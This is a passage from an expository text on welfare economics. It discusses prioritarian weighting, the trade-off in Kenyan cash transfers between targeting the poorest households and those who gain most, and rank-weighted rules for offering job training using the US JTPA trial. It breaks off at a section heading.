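Michael Otsuka and Voorhoeve objected in 2009 with a case involving one person. Suppose that only Tom is affected, and that he is equally likely to be badly off or well off. X would still raise him from 10 to 20 if he is badly off, and Y would raise him from 80 to 91 if he is well off. An ex post prioritarian chooses X for Tom, although Y has the higher expected value for him. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it would be reasonable to choose Y. If Tom turned out to be badly off, the planner could tell him that he had had an equal chance of a larger benefit. The planner could not say this if Tom had been certain to be badly off and Ted had received the gain.

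Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the weights should change when a choice involves more than one person. Parfit restates their point with a patient called Jack, who can have one treatment that lets him live to 70 or another that gives him equal chances of living to 60 or 90. In the first case, the gamble is only just worth taking for Jack. In the second, the possible loss is still Jack's, from 70 to 60, but the possible gain is Jill's, from 70 to 90. A prioritarian gives the same answer in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve say that the gamble is not justified in the second case, since Jill's extra years do not compensate Jack, and that prioritarians overlook the separateness of persons.

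Wlodek Rabinowicz noticed this gap between prudence and prioritarian morality in 2002 and did not count it against the priority view. Parfit defends the view in more detail. He says that Tom faces the same levels, the same odds and the same two options whether or not Ted is there, so if Tom can complain about Y when Ted is there, he can make the same complaint when he is alone. Parfit also thinks that people who decide for a stranger without knowing the stranger's preferences should be more cautious than the stranger need be. If Tom can tell the planner that he prefers Y, respect for his autonomy is a reason to do as he asks. Finally, the two hells contain no inequality, so concern about gaps between people cannot explain why the first is worse.

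The reply about Tom's complaint is strong against anyone who thinks X is right when Ted is present and Y is right when he is absent. It gives weaker support to the claim that X is right when Tom is alone. For that claim, Parfit has to rely on caution, but a person may sensibly want to take a good gamble.

Zambrano's formula for incomes, described earlier, produces the pattern that Otsuka and Voorhoeve want. It converts each possible distribution into a representative level and then averages over the possibilities. For Tom and Ted, using square roots, the representative level is 45.0 under X and 40.3 under Y, so X ranks higher. For Tom alone, the representative level is his own, and Y ranks higher, by 50.5 to 50. If one other person is certain to be at 50, X ranks higher again, by 48.7 to 47.6. This fits what Otsuka told Parfit: once other people's situations count, he might agree with a prioritarian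 about what to do and disagree only about why.

The objection therefore has little force against an agency that divides places among thousands of people, where both sides will often make the same choices. It matters more for software that recommends one of several treatments to a patient when nobody else is competing for them. Concave weights would tilt the recommendation towards the safer option, and it would be better to ask what the patient wants.

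### How large the weights should be

Parfit acknowledges that the priority view does not specify how much priority to give the worse-off, but each verdict about a case puts a bound on the amount. The table shows the inequality aversion a prioritarian using a power function would need to agree with each verdict. The well-being levels in Parfit's cases are his own, and those in the other cases are illustrative.

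| Verdict | Preferred outcome | Rejected outcome | ε needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagel: help the disabled child | 60 and 25 | 75 and 20 | above 1 |
| Parfit's Divided World: prefer equality | everyone at 140 | half at 100, half at 200 | above about 1.2 |
| Parfit's moderate egalitarian: reject a costly inequality | everyone at 100 | half at 70, half at 200 | above about 2.3 |
| Harsanyi: teach the mathematician | 75 and 10 | 60 and 10.5 | below about 1.8 |

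Someone who shares the first, second and fourth verdicts needs an ε between 1.2 and 1.8. No power function fits both the third and fourth, but a function that is nearly straight up to 100 and much flatter above it would fit both. These bounds depend on where the scale starts, as the ranking of the test scores did earlier. If every level in Nagel's case were 100 points higher, the threshold would rise from 1 to about 3.5. Parfit warns that such figures look more precise than the differences they describe.

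A planner may not need more precision than this. Suppose that well-being rises with the square root of income for the three applicants, whose incomes are 4, 9 and 64. An ε for well-being from 0 (the utilitarian view) to 2.3 then corresponds to an ε for income from 0.5 to 1.65, well inside the range in which B gets the grant.

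## Cash transfers in Kenya: the poorest households or those who gain most

Agencies that hand out cash in low-income countries can rarely observe what a household earns or spends. Many use a proxy means test, which *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) describes as a simple model that infers poverty from a household's recorded features. The agency then pays households, starting with those predicted to be poorest, until the budget runs out. The model cannot rank households that are missing from the agency's registry, and the median registry in low- and middle-income countries covers 21% of households.

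A proxy means test is a form of risk-based targeting, so it ignores how much each household would gain from the money. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) use a trial of cash grants from GiveDirectly, a charity Niehaus co-founded, to examine whether such tests choose the right households when the aim is to maximise a concave welfare function.

### The trial

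The trial took place between 2014 and 2017 in 653 villages in Siaya County, a poor rural area of western Kenya. Researchers randomly divided the area into zones where two thirds of villages would get transfers and zones where one third would, then randomly chose the villages within each zone. In the chosen villages, GiveDirectly paid every household that lived under a thatched roof, which was 35–40% of all households. Each household received 87,000 Kenyan shillings, or about 1,000 US dollars, in three instalments over eight months, regardless of how many members it had. After adjustment for Kenya's lower prices, this was worth 1,871 dollars, about 75% of what an average household spent in a year. The dollar figures below all include this adjustment.

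Surveyors returned between 9 and 31 months after the payments were due to begin. The researchers randomised this interval too, to track how effects changed over time. The analysis covers the 4,749 eligible households with usable data from before and after, in both villages that received money and villages that did not.

Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2017), in *GE Effects of Cash Transfers*, committed to the comparison before estimating any of the effects it uses. They later departed from the plan in one respect, picking 16 predictors by hand because their rule for choosing them turned out to be ambiguous. The predictors are the kinds of facts that real proxy means tests use, including household size, whether there are children or elderly members, whether the respondent is a widow, ownership of land, livestock and a television or radio, and the number of meals eaten the day before.

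### Predicting poverty and gains

For each household, the researchers predicted consumption per head without the transfer and the amount by which the transfer would raise total consumption. They made the first prediction with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits households by their characteristics into groups with similar outcomes. They made the second with a causal forest, which uses splits that separate households with large treatment effects from those with small ones.

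The researchers divided the sample into five parts and predicted outcomes in each part with forests trained on the other four, so no household's own result influenced its prediction. They averaged each prediction over seven quarterly points after the transfer. They labelled the half with the lowest predicted consumption "most deprived" and the half with the largest predicted gains "most impacted", and a household could belong to both. They repeated the procedure with 150 random divisions of the data and averaged the results.

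The researchers used the forests only to sort households into groups, then measured how each group fared by comparing its members in treated and untreated villages. This matters because an extreme prediction is often partly due to chance, and would then exaggerate how poor the household is or how much it gains.

### The two halves compared

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) gave the first estimates in a working paper with the same title. Without transfers, the most deprived half of households consumed 503 dollars per person per year, 45% less than the 911 dollars consumed by the most impacted half. The transfer raised a household's yearly consumption by 247 dollars in the deprived half and by 405 dollars in the impacted half, which is 64% more. The published version reports the same gains. Only 26% of the impacted half also belonged to the deprived half.

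The gap in consumption is well established, but the gap in gains is much less certain. In the working paper, the impacted half gained about 159 dollars more than the deprived half, with a preferred 95% interval from 268 dollars more to 31 dollars less. When the researchers let an algorithm choose the predictors instead, the deprived half gained 308 dollars and the impacted half 397, so the impacted half's advantage fell from 64% to 29%. They could reject the hypothesis that the transfer raised every household's consumption equally, but not the same hypothesis for assets or income, where the halves differed by only 34 and 15 dollars.

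Household size was the most important predictor of both poverty and gains. The deprived households had three members on average and the impacted ones six. The gain per person was therefore higher in the deprived half, at roughly $83 compared with $67. But each grant to a large household reaches more people, so the higher gain per person does not settle which half to pay. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that large households can more easily spare someone for a risky venture with higher returns. The impacted households were also more likely to have taken out a loan in the previous year and to have had one refused, which suggests they had uses for money but not enough of it.

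### How much inequality aversion it takes

To compare the two halves, the planner needs a welfare function. The researchers sum a concave function over people, so a household with n members and total consumption y contributes

n · f(y/n), where f(c) = (1 − e^(−αc)) / α, or simply c when α = 0.

Under this function, an extra dollar for someone who consumes c has weight e^(−αc). The parameter α does the same job as ε in the power family, but here equal dollar steps reduce the weight by equal proportions. At α = 0.001, a person's weight halves with every 693 dollars of consumption. The planner ranks households by their predicted contribution to welfare,

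n · [ f(ĉ + τ̂/n) − f(ĉ) ],

where ĉ is predicted consumption per head without the transfer and τ̂ the household's predicted gain. For small gains this is close to e^(−αĉ) · τ̂, the household's whole gain multiplied by the weight of its members.

The researchers treat α = 0.001 as their central case because people's choices between gambles in a Nairobi laboratory experiment implied about that value. They follow Harsanyi in using attitudes to risk as a guide to how much inequality matters, and Rawls's objection to this applies here. Other researchers look at which households a programme chose and infer the weights that would justify the choice.

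The planner has enough money for half the households. The table gives the share of recipients who would come from the deprived half.

| α | Consumption rise that halves a person's weight | Consumption (2022 version) | Consumption (published) | Assets (published) | Income (published) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 26% | 26% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.0005 | $1,386 | 27% | 43% | 49% | 51% |
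| 0.001 | $693 | 29% | 54% | 63% | 54% |
| 0.0075 | $92 | 35% | 91% | 92% | 74% |
| 0.015 | $46 | 36% | 96% | 96% | 81% |

The two versions give very different results, and the published one fits the formula. At α = 0.015, a dollar for someone who consumes 911 dollars counts about 1/455 as much as a dollar for someone who consumes 503. A gain that is 64% larger cannot make up for that, yet in the 2022 version the planner would still send 64% of transfers to households outside the deprived half. The American Economic Review's *Erratum* (2025) corrects a label in the results for assets, where α = 0.0010 had appeared as 0.010.

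The change affects the main conclusion. In 2022, Haushofer and colleagues wrote that targeting by deprivation alone was generally unattractive even for a highly redistributive planner. In the published abstract, they make an exception for planners with "extremely redistributive" preferences. At average consumption, α = 0.0075 corresponds to an ε of about 5.5, and a planner with that α would choose 91% of recipients from the deprived half. Even at α = 0.015, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the planner would choose exactly the deprived half, but they could not reject an overlap above 95%.

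Deprivation targeting does much better if the only alternative is to pay the most impacted half. In the 2022 version, the switching point was α = 0.012 for consumption and assets and 0.010 for income, but the published figures replace the welfare calculations behind those thresholds. A rough check with the group averages gives a far lower threshold of about 0.0012, above which 247 · e^(−503α) is greater than 405 · e^(−911α) and paying the deprived half is better. With a power function, the same averages give a threshold of ε = 0.83, a little below the logarithmic case, ε = 1. Someone who shared Nagel's verdict about the two children, which needed an ε above 1, would therefore choose the deprived half over the impacted half, though a mixture would be better still.

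The researchers also tried power functions, under which 43% of recipients would come from the deprived half at ε = 1 and 64% at ε = 4. They first added the same constant to every household's outcome so that the lowest was 200 dollars. As with the test scores earlier, this changes how strongly a given ε favours the worse-off, so these shares do not correspond to the same ε applied to actual consumption.

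Haushofer and colleagues worried in 2022 that paying those who gain most would deepen existing inequalities, since groups such as widows seemed to gain less. Widows made up 36% of the most deprived half of respondents and 12% of the half that gained most. The concern is most serious for a utilitarian planner. In the group the researchers identify as socially optimal, 32% were widows, almost as many as in the most deprived half.

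But poor households that gain little could miss out more than once. In the first round, 23% of all households were in the deprived half and received nothing. In a simulated second round at α = 0.001, only 11% of these households would receive a transfer.

### Averages inside a concave function

The rough check above assumed that everyone in a half consumed that half's average. The planner's ranking formula makes a similar simplification on a smaller scale. It applies a concave function to ĉ, the predicted average consumption of households with the same characteristics, which is not the same as applying the function to each household's consumption and then averaging the results.

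Suppose a cell contains people with identical records. Half of them are at 4 and half at 64, each would gain 5 from a grant, and the planner uses square roots. The average is 34, so the formula gives √39 − √34 = 0.41. The actual average gain is 0.65, because people at 4 move to 9, a gain of 1 in square roots, and people at 64 move to 69, a gain of 0.31.

This can reverse the planner's choice. In a second cell, everyone is at 20 and would also gain 5, which would raise each person's welfare by √25 − √20 = 0.53. A planner who uses averages would give the money to the second cell, although it would add more welfare in the first.

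For square roots, logarithms and the exponential function in the Kenyan study, welfare weights fall steeply among the poor and more gently among the better-off. Spread around an average therefore raises the average weight, so when gains are equal, a planner who ignores the spread undervalues cells that mix poor and comfortable people. The undervaluation is larger if the poorest people in a cell also gain most. If they gain least, it shrinks and can even become an overvaluation.

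The remedy is to transform the recorded outcomes before fitting any model. In the first cell, untreated people have an average square root of (2 + 8)/2 = 5, and treated people have (3 + 8.31)/2 = 5.65. The difference is the correct 0.65, and the planner can estimate it from a trial without knowing any one person's gain. Haushofer and colleagues define welfare by the outcomes households actually reach, so 0.41 is wrong for their objective, though a planner who wants ex ante priority would accept it.

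They knew of the alternative and gave two reasons for not using it. First, separate predictions show the trade-off between poverty and gains, which a single prediction of welfare would hide. Second, they report that models trained on transformed outcomes performed poorly because the values ranged so widely. This difficulty is easy to see when inequality aversion is strong. At α = 0.015, αf(c) is 0.53 for someone who consumes 50 dollars, 0.9994 for someone at 500 and 0.999999 for someone at 900, so nearly all the information about welfare comes from the few poorest households in the sample.

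The exponential function also partly protects against the error. If consumption varies around the cell average in the same way in every cell, the variation multiplies every cell's welfare gain by the same factor, and the ranking stays correct. The ranking goes wrong when consumption varies more in some cells than in others, and the damage grows quickly with α. Suppose consumption is normally distributed in two cells, with a standard deviation of 200 dollars in the first and 300 in the second. Relative to the first cell, the second should get about 2.5% more weight than the formula gives it if α is 0.001, and about four times the formula's weight if α is 0.0075. The published shares for a mildly inequality-averse planner are therefore more reliable than those in the bottom rows of the table.

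Consumption per head is also an average, the household's total divided by its members. Transforming the data cannot remove this averaging, because the surveys did not record who in the household consumed what. A poor widow in a large, comfortable household therefore counts as comfortable.

### What simpler models would have concluded

Agencies that build proxy means tests have commonly used ordinary least squares (OLS), which fits a linear formula to the data. Haushofer and colleagues tried OLS and LASSO, a version that shrinks weak relationships towards zero. With these methods, they predicted each household's gain by subtracting its predicted outcome without the transfer from its predicted outcome with it.

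The methods gave quite different results for the same villages. With forests, 26% of the households with the largest predicted gains were in the deprived half, compared with 52% with LASSO and 59% with OLS. A planner who relied on OLS would therefore see much less conflict between helping the poorest and helping those who gain most than one who relied on forests.

The linear models were wrong about who would benefit. OLS predicted that its recommended recipients would gain 815 dollars each, but they gained 346. LASSO predicted 487 dollars, and its recipients gained 324. The average gain for all eligible households was 310 dollars, so neither method did much better than choosing at random. Households recommended by the forests gained 439 dollars.

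The problem arises partly from estimating a household's gain by subtracting its predicted consumption without the transfer from its predicted consumption with it. If a model underestimates what some kind of household would consume without the transfer, that household looks both poorer and more responsive to the transfer than it is. These errors make the poorest households appear to gain most. An agency could therefore choose the wrong recipients, and would expect far more from its programme than it could deliver.

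### Skipped meals

Food was the only area that showed little conflict between the two aims. The food index combined answers to questions about the previous week, such as how often adults and children had skipped meals or gone to bed hungry. The transfer improved the index by 0.14 in the deprived half and by 0.12 in the impacted half, a difference well within the range of chance. This would be expected if people who eat too little spend extra money on food.

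Haushofer and colleagues think the result comes partly from how the index measures food. It behaves like a measure of food per person, and the same grant buys less per person in a larger household. Total household food consumption rose by 73 dollars in the deprived half and 131 in the impacted half, although the interval for the difference between these increases also included zero.

Their adjustment makes sense for an agency that wants to compare the total effects of equally expensive grants. But the index may be closer to the aim of an anti-hunger programme, which is to keep people from going without meals. On that measure, a planner gives up nothing by paying the poorest and does not need to choose a degree of inequality aversion.

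### Effects on the neighbours

The money also reached people who did not receive a grant. An earlier analysis of the trial estimated that each dollar of transfers raised local economic activity by 2.5 dollars. If every household benefited equally from its neighbours' grants, the ranking would not change, because under the exponential function adding the same amount to everyone's consumption multiplies all the weights by the same factor. It would matter if shopkeepers, for example, appeared to gain a lot from their own grants when they were really gaining from their neighbours' spending. Grants to shopkeepers would then achieve less than the estimates suggest.

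The researchers tested whether the forests could predict who would gain among ineligible households in treated villages, who could only have gained indirectly, and among eligible households in untreated villages, some of which had many treated villages nearby. The forests did not reliably predict gains in either group. Among the eligible households, those with the largest predicted gains gained less than average. This is some evidence that the main results reflect the direct effects of the grants, but both tests are indirect, and the sample of ineligible households was only about half as large as the main one.

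It is harder to find out whose grants help the neighbours most, because GiveDirectly used the thatched-roof rule everywhere and the trial contains no villages where better-off households received the money instead. Haushofer and colleagues say that an experiment varying the eligibility rule would need an implausibly large sample.

### Choosing when the data leave a range

Data from more villages with the same eligibility rule would not answer that question. An effect is partially identified when even unlimited data of the available kind would narrow it only to a range of values. Zambrano works out what an inequality-averse planner should do in such cases. The planner lists the states of the world that are consistent with the data and calculates the representative income that each option would produce in each state. Zambrano then derives three rules for choosing among the options, each reflecting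 a different attitude to uncertainty.

Suppose an agency pays the poorest households and knows this gives a representative income of 25. It is considering paying the households with the largest predicted gains instead. Representative income would then be 49 if their spending helps the neighbours a lot and 16 if it does not. The agency measures welfare as the square root of representative income.

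A Bayesian planner assigns probabilities to the states and chooses the option with the higher expected representative income. Here the planner switches if the favourable state has a probability above 27%.

A planner who uses maximin across states keeps the current rule, because its worst case is 25 and the alternative's is 16. Rawls distinguished maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty from maximin as a criterion for distribution.

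A planner who uses minimax regret compares each choice with the best choice for each state and minimizes the largest possible loss. Keeping the current rule risks losing 24 in representative income, and switching everywhere risks losing 9. Switching in a randomly chosen 74% of villages lowers the largest possible loss to about 6.9. Representative income is then 18.1 instead of 25 if the new rule turns out badly, and 42.1 instead of 49 if it turns out well.

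Two of these answers change if the planner uses average square roots instead of representative incomes. The Bayesian planner then switches only if the probability of the favourable state is above 33%, and the minimax-regret planner switches in 67% of villages. Both become more cautious, for the same reason as in Zambrano's example with logarithms. When the data identify the state, the three rules agree.

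The maximin answer is the same under both versions, because taking square roots does not change the order of 16 and 25. The agency would keep its current rule even if the favourable figure were 490, since maximin depends only on the worst case.

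## Job training in the United States: weighting earnings by rank

When weights depend on earnings rank, a planner cannot score people one at a time, as the planner in Kenya could score households, because each decision can change other people's ranks. In "Equality-Minded Treatment Choice" (2021), Kitagawa and Tetenov worked out how to learn a rule under such weights and applied the method to an American trial of job training. Their planner trains fewer people as the weight on low earners increases.

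### The trial

Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) in 1982 to pay for training for people who face barriers to work. *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a trial of the program that the Department of Labor commissioned in 1986. More than 20,000 eligible people applied in 16 local areas between November 1987 and September 1989. Researchers randomly assigned them to a group that could enrol or a control group that could not for 18 months. Training usually took three to four months and cost about $2,400 per participant.

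*The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997) evaluates the experiment. Kitagawa and Tetenov use 9,223 adults from its sample, all aged 22 or over and with records of their schooling and earlier earnings. Two thirds of them were offered a place. The outcome is total earnings over the 30 months after assignment.

Many people turned the offer down. In a similar adult sample, *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (Burgh and Melo, 2026) counts 66.1% of those with an offer as enrolling, compared with 1.5% of those without one. Kitagawa and Tetenov define the treatment as the offer of training, and so does *Stochastic Treatment Choice with Empirical Welfare Updating* (2022), which uses the same trial. This definition suits an agency that can offer places but cannot make people take them.

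The rules may use only years of education and earnings in the year before the trial. Kitagawa and Tetenov leave out race, sex and age because selecting people on them is often illegal or socially unacceptable. They also want characteristics that an agency can check, since applicants might misreport anything else to get a place.

The trial has limits that apply under any welfare function. GAO notes that the 16 areas were not necessarily representative of the country and that many people in the control group found training elsewhere. Adults with an offer earned about $300 to $600 a year more than the controls in the first few years, but by the fifth year chance could explain the difference.

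### One group's answer depends on another's

Suppose two people have identical records. Without training, each would earn 10. With training, one would earn 5 and the other 20, but the agency cannot tell in advance who would earn more. A third person is outside the programme. The table applies the rank weights 5, 3 and 1, as in the grant example.

| Third person earns | Weighted total, pair untrained | Weighted total, pair trained |
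| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 110 (earnings 10, 10, 30) | 115 (earnings 5, 20, 30) |
| 0 | 40 (earnings 0, 10, 10) | 35 (earnings 0, 5, 20) |

Training the pair is the better choice if the third person earns 30 and the worse choice if the third person earns nothing. If the third person earns 30, the pair hold the two lowest ranks. The loss of 5 then has weight 5 and the gain of 10 has weight 3, so the weighted gain (30) exceeds the weighted loss (25). If the third person earns nothing, the pair hold the two highest ranks and the weights are 3 and 1, so the weighted loss (15) exceeds the weighted gain (10).

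A planner who adds up the square roots of earnings would train the pair in both cases, because the pair's total rises from 6.32 to 6.71 whatever the third person earns. Economists call this property independence, meaning that if one distribution is better than another, it stays better when the same people are added to both. Unlike rank-dependent welfare, sums of concave functions have this property.

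In practice the third person stands for another group of applicants, whose earnings depend on whether the agency trains them. The agency therefore has to decide on both groups together. Kitagawa and Tetenov illustrate this with two equally large groups whose earnings follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Training changes the spread of earnings but not the median. A wider spread stretches the upper tail and raises the average, so a utilitarian trains any group whose spread widens, regardless of the other group. Under standard Gini welfare, the opposite choice is best when the change in spread is small. Training both groups is best if it greatly narrows both distributions or greatly widens both.

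The difficulty disappears when training improves the whole distribution of earnings within each group, meaning that the number of people earning more than any given amount does not fall. Every rank-weighted planner then agrees with the utilitarian, and the agency can decide group by group. The planners can disagree only when training raises earnings in one part of a group's distribution and lowers them in another.

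### From trial records to a rule

Kitagawa and Tetenov write rank-dependent welfare in a form that avoids ranking anybody. For the extended Gini family, it is

W = ∫ S(y)^(k−1) dy, with y running upwards from 0,

where S(y) is the share of people who earn more than y. Take the incomes 4, 16 and 64. Everyone has more than y until y reaches 4, then two thirds of people do until 16, and one third until 64. With k = 2, the formula gives 4 + 12 × 2/3 + 48 × 1/3 = 28, the plain average. With k = 3, the shares are squared, and the result is 4 + 12 × 4/9 + 48 × 1/9 = 14.7, the same standard Gini welfare as before.

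Terschuur (2025), in *Locally Robust Policy Learning*, expresses standard Gini welfare by subtracting the gap between two people's incomes from their sum, halving the result and averaging over all pairs. The halved result is the lower of the two incomes, so standard Gini welfare is the average income of the poorer of two people drawn at random. With three people and repeated draws allowed, the poorest person has the lower income in five of the nine possible draws, the middle person in three and the richest in one, which gives the weights 5, 3 and 1. By the same reasoning, k = 6 gives the average income of the poorest of five people drawn at random. A planner may find it easier to choose k using this interpretation than using the formula.

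To estimate the welfare of a rule, Kitagawa and Tetenov use the reweighting described earlier. They keep only the participants whose assignment matched the rule, counting those with an offer 1.5 times and those without one 3 times. For each level of earnings y, they estimate S(y) under the rule by dividing the weighted count of people who earned more than y by 9,223. They then raise each estimate to the power k − 1 and add the results over all levels of y.

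The weights in a finite sample rarely add up to exactly 9,223, so the estimated shares can start slightly above or below 100%. Adding a constant to everyone's earnings can then change which rule comes out best. Kitagawa and Tetenov also offer a version that rescales the weights, which prevents this.

Finally, the planner picks the rule in a permitted class that has the highest estimate. Kitagawa and Tetenov try two classes. A quadrant rule sets one threshold for education and one for earlier earnings, and offers places to people on a given side of both. A linear rule divides the plane of education and earlier earnings with a straight line and offers places to everybody on one side.

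Without such a limit, the rule could pick out individuals, because few people have exactly the same schooling and earlier earnings. Among people with an offer, it could choose those who went on to earn a lot and pass over those who earned little. Among people without an offer, it could choose the low earners and pass over the high earners. Low earners would then have a weight of zero, and the estimate would come from high earners alone. The estimate would be very high, but the rule would be useless for new applicants.

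### What the theorems guarantee

If places are unlimited, some rule without a lottery is always at least as good as any rule with one. A lottery mixes the distributions that its component rules produce. Because the power function in the formula is convex, the welfare of the mixture is never higher than the average welfare of the components, so at least one component does at least as well as the lottery.

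The pair from the earlier example shows why, if we treat them as the whole population. Standard Gini welfare is 10 if the agency trains nobody, 8.75 if it trains everyone, and 8.44 if it trains a random half of people with this record. The lottery does worst because it adds inequality between people with identical records. Ex ante prioritarians may still like the lottery because they care about people's chances, but Kitagawa and Tetenov's planner looks only at final earnings.

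The result may not hold when places are limited. An agency with one place and two identical applicants has little choice but to draw lots. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore assume that if a rule selects more people than there are places, the agency assigns the places at random among them, and they compute welfare on that basis.

Their main theorem limits the learned rule's regret, or shortfall from the best rule in the class. Averaged over the samples that the trial might have drawn, regret is at most

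C · ω(0) · (Υ/κ) · √(v/n).

Here n is the number of participants, ω(0) is the weight on the lowest rank, and Υ measures how common very high outcomes are. The chance of being in each arm of the trial is at least κ, which is one third. The VC dimension v measures the flexibility of the class. It is the largest number of points that the rules can divide in every possible way. For lines in a plane, this number is three. C is a constant that is the same for every problem.

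The bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many participants. It rises as the planner gives more weight to the poorest, because it is proportional to ω(0), which equals k − 1. At k = 6 it is two and a half times as high as for the standard Gini, and it grows without limit as the objective approaches the Rawlsian one. This is one reason to choose a moderate k when the sample is small.

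Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove that no other method of learning a non-randomised rule from the data can have regret that shrinks faster in every situation their assumptions allow. The worst case in their proof is a population where training helps some groups and hurts others by amounts that shrink as the sample grows, so even a large sample isn't enough to tell with certainty which groups benefit. Opocher points out that such worst cases are often implausible, and that the guarantee applies to the procedure, not to the recommendation from any one sample. C has no stated value, so the bound gives no dollar figure for the JTPA rules either.

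The rank-weighted planner has the same root-n rate as a utilitarian planner, which is surprising because it needs much more of the data. This rate depends on several assumptions, and random assignment secures the main one, that people with the same characteristics have the same prospects in both arms. In observational studies, the planner has to estimate each person's chance of treatment, and flexible estimates can slow the rate.

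The trial does not guarantee that one person's earnings are unaffected by who else receives training, as the estimates assume. If trainees take jobs that other applicants would have had, the estimates count the trainees' gains but may omit part of the others' losses.

The method also assumes that the agency cannot redistribute earnings afterwards. If it could, it would do better to train the pair, collect their 25 and give each of them 12.5. A planner who can redistribute effectively through taxes therefore has much less reason to use rank weights in the allocation rule.

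### Earnings under each rule

The table gives Kitagawa and Tetenov's estimates, with welfare as representative income in dollars over 30 months.

| Rule | Average (k = 2) | Standard Gini (k = 3) | Extended Gini (k = 6) | Share offered training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 15,311 | 6,769 | 1,561 | 0% |
| Everybody | 16,487 | 7,423 | 1,786 | 100% |
| Quadrant, best for k = 2 | 16,646 | 7,490 | 1,807 | 95% |
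| Quadrant, best for k = 3 | 16,462 | 7,522 | 1,828 | 80% |
| Quadrant, best for k = 6 | 16,153 | 7,388 | 1,835 | 52% |
| Linear, best for k = 2 | 16,670 | 7,528 | 1,820 | 96% |
| Linear, best for k = 3 | 16,489 | 7,537 | 1,839 | 78% |
| Linear, best for k = 6 | 16,154 | 7,405 | 1,852 | 51% |

Offering training to everybody instead of nobody raises average earnings by 8%, standard Gini welfare by 10% and the k = 6 measure by 14%. Choosing the right rule adds much less. Switching from the quadrant rule that is best for average earnings to the one that is best for standard Gini welfare lowers average earnings by $184 and raises representative income by $32. The Gini coefficient, calculated from the first two columns, falls from 0.550 to 0.543.

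The shape of the rule matters about as much as the weights. The linear rule that maximises average earnings has a standard Gini welfare of $7,528, slightly higher than the $7,522 of the quadrant rule that maximises Gini welfare, and it also has higher average earnings. An agency that uses thresholds could therefore do slightly better on both measures by switching to a sloping line, if its staff can apply one.

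The best rule stays the same over ranges of k, then changes abruptly. The linear rule that is best for the average is also best at k = 2.25, 2.5 and 2.75, and the rule that is best at k = 6 is also best at 7, 8 and 9. Officials who disagree mildly about inequality may therefore agree on a rule.

### Why more concern for the poor means fewer places

The agency in this exercise has no budget limit, so excluding one applicant does not free a place for a poorer one. At k = 6, the planner excludes nearly half of the applicants because the estimates suggest that offering them training would worsen the distribution of earnings.

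Kitagawa and Tetenov compare the earnings distributions under two quadrant rules, one best for average earnings and the other best for standard Gini welfare. The first rule produces clearly higher earnings in the top fifth, while the second produces higher earnings between about the 40th and 80th percentiles. The additional people trained under the first rule tend to have higher prior earnings, and the training offer appears to raise earnings at the top of their distribution and lower them in the middle.

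A utilitarian counts the gains and losses equally and accepts the trade. Under the standard Gini, a dollar at the 60th percentile has four times the weight of a dollar at the 90th, and the losses outweigh the gains. Under k = 6, the dollar at the 60th percentile has 256 times the weight. One possible reason for losses in the middle is that people with steady jobs give up wages while they train and may not make up the difference within 30 months.

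Greater concern for inequality does not always mean fewer places. Terschuur studied preschool attendance and adult earnings in a long-running American household survey. Preschool raised earnings on average but lowered them for children with highly educated mothers and high parental income. The rule that maximised Gini welfare still sent some children to preschool even though preschool would lower their average earnings, because the fall in inequality made up for the loss. The effect on places depends on whether treatment widens or narrows the spread of outcomes, which can differ between programmes.

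The JTPA evidence about the spread is thin. Kitagawa and Tetenov give no margins of error for the table, and they evaluate each rule on the same sample they used to choose it. If the 80% group lies inside the 95% group, the Gini planner withholds training from about 1,400 people, who would have gained about $1,230 each on average. A rough calculation puts the standard error of that average gain at about $950, since the standard deviation of earnings in the trial is about $16,700. The trial therefore cannot reliably show whether these people gain at all, and it is harder still to show that the gains go to the top and the losses to the middle.

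Burgh and Melo find almost no conflict between average earnings and concern for the worst-off in the same trial. They study 9,872 adults, use the logarithm of earnings, and estimate the effect of enrolling in training rather than of being offered it. They compare maximising the overall average with maximising the average of a poorest fraction (discussed in the next section). They estimate that only 22% of people would gain from training. With enough places for half the sample, every objective selects exactly this 22%. With places for a tenth, the selections differ for 8% of people, and maximising the average of the poorest quarter raises that average by only 0.005 log points, or half a percent.

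Burgh and Melo explain that such concern changes a rule when there are too few places for everyone who would gain, the gains are large enough to lift people out of the bottom of the distribution, and people at the bottom tend to gain more than others. In data on college attendance, where 96% of people have positive estimated gains, the same comparison gives the poorest group 0.171 log points.

Burgh and Melo's explanation holds for the outcomes they use, which are averages for people with the same characteristics. With these averages, training either raises or lowers each person's predicted earnings, and any planner who prefers higher earnings trains those whose predicted earnings rise. The averages omit the spread within a group, which drives Kitagawa and Tetenov's result. Using a household's predicted consumption in Kenya is the same simplification. The 22% figure is also fragile. The trial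 shows only what happens when almost nobody enrols and when about two thirds do, so they have to extrapolate to everyone else. Their average estimated gain is −0.17 log points, whereas a standard method that uses the random offer to estimate the effect of enrolment gives +0.116.

### Whose earnings set the ranks

Kitagawa and Tetenov rank the trial's participants only against one another, although all of them are poor enough to qualify for the programme. They do this for simplicity and say that policymakers are more likely to care about inequality in the whole population. The method needs little change. If the participants make up a share η of the country, with earnings distribution F, and everyone else has distribution H, the planner applies the welfare formula to the mixture

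J = ηF + (1 − η)H.

Ranking participants within a different population could reverse the results. Suppose all the participants fall in the poorest fifth of the country whatever the agency does. Their standard Gini weights run from 2 down to 0 when they are ranked among themselves, but only from 2 to 1.6 when they are ranked within the country, so a national planner would treat them almost as a utilitarian would. Even at k = 6, national ranking gives the poorest participant only about 2.4 times the weight of the richest. A national planner who cares about inequality might therefore prefer something close to the 95% rule.

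Likewise, when the third person was richer, the pair held the low ranks, so training them was worthwhile. A planner who counts the rest of the country tolerates more inequality among the poor, because every participant is badly off by national standards. An agency should therefore decide which population to count before it chooses k.

### Who pays

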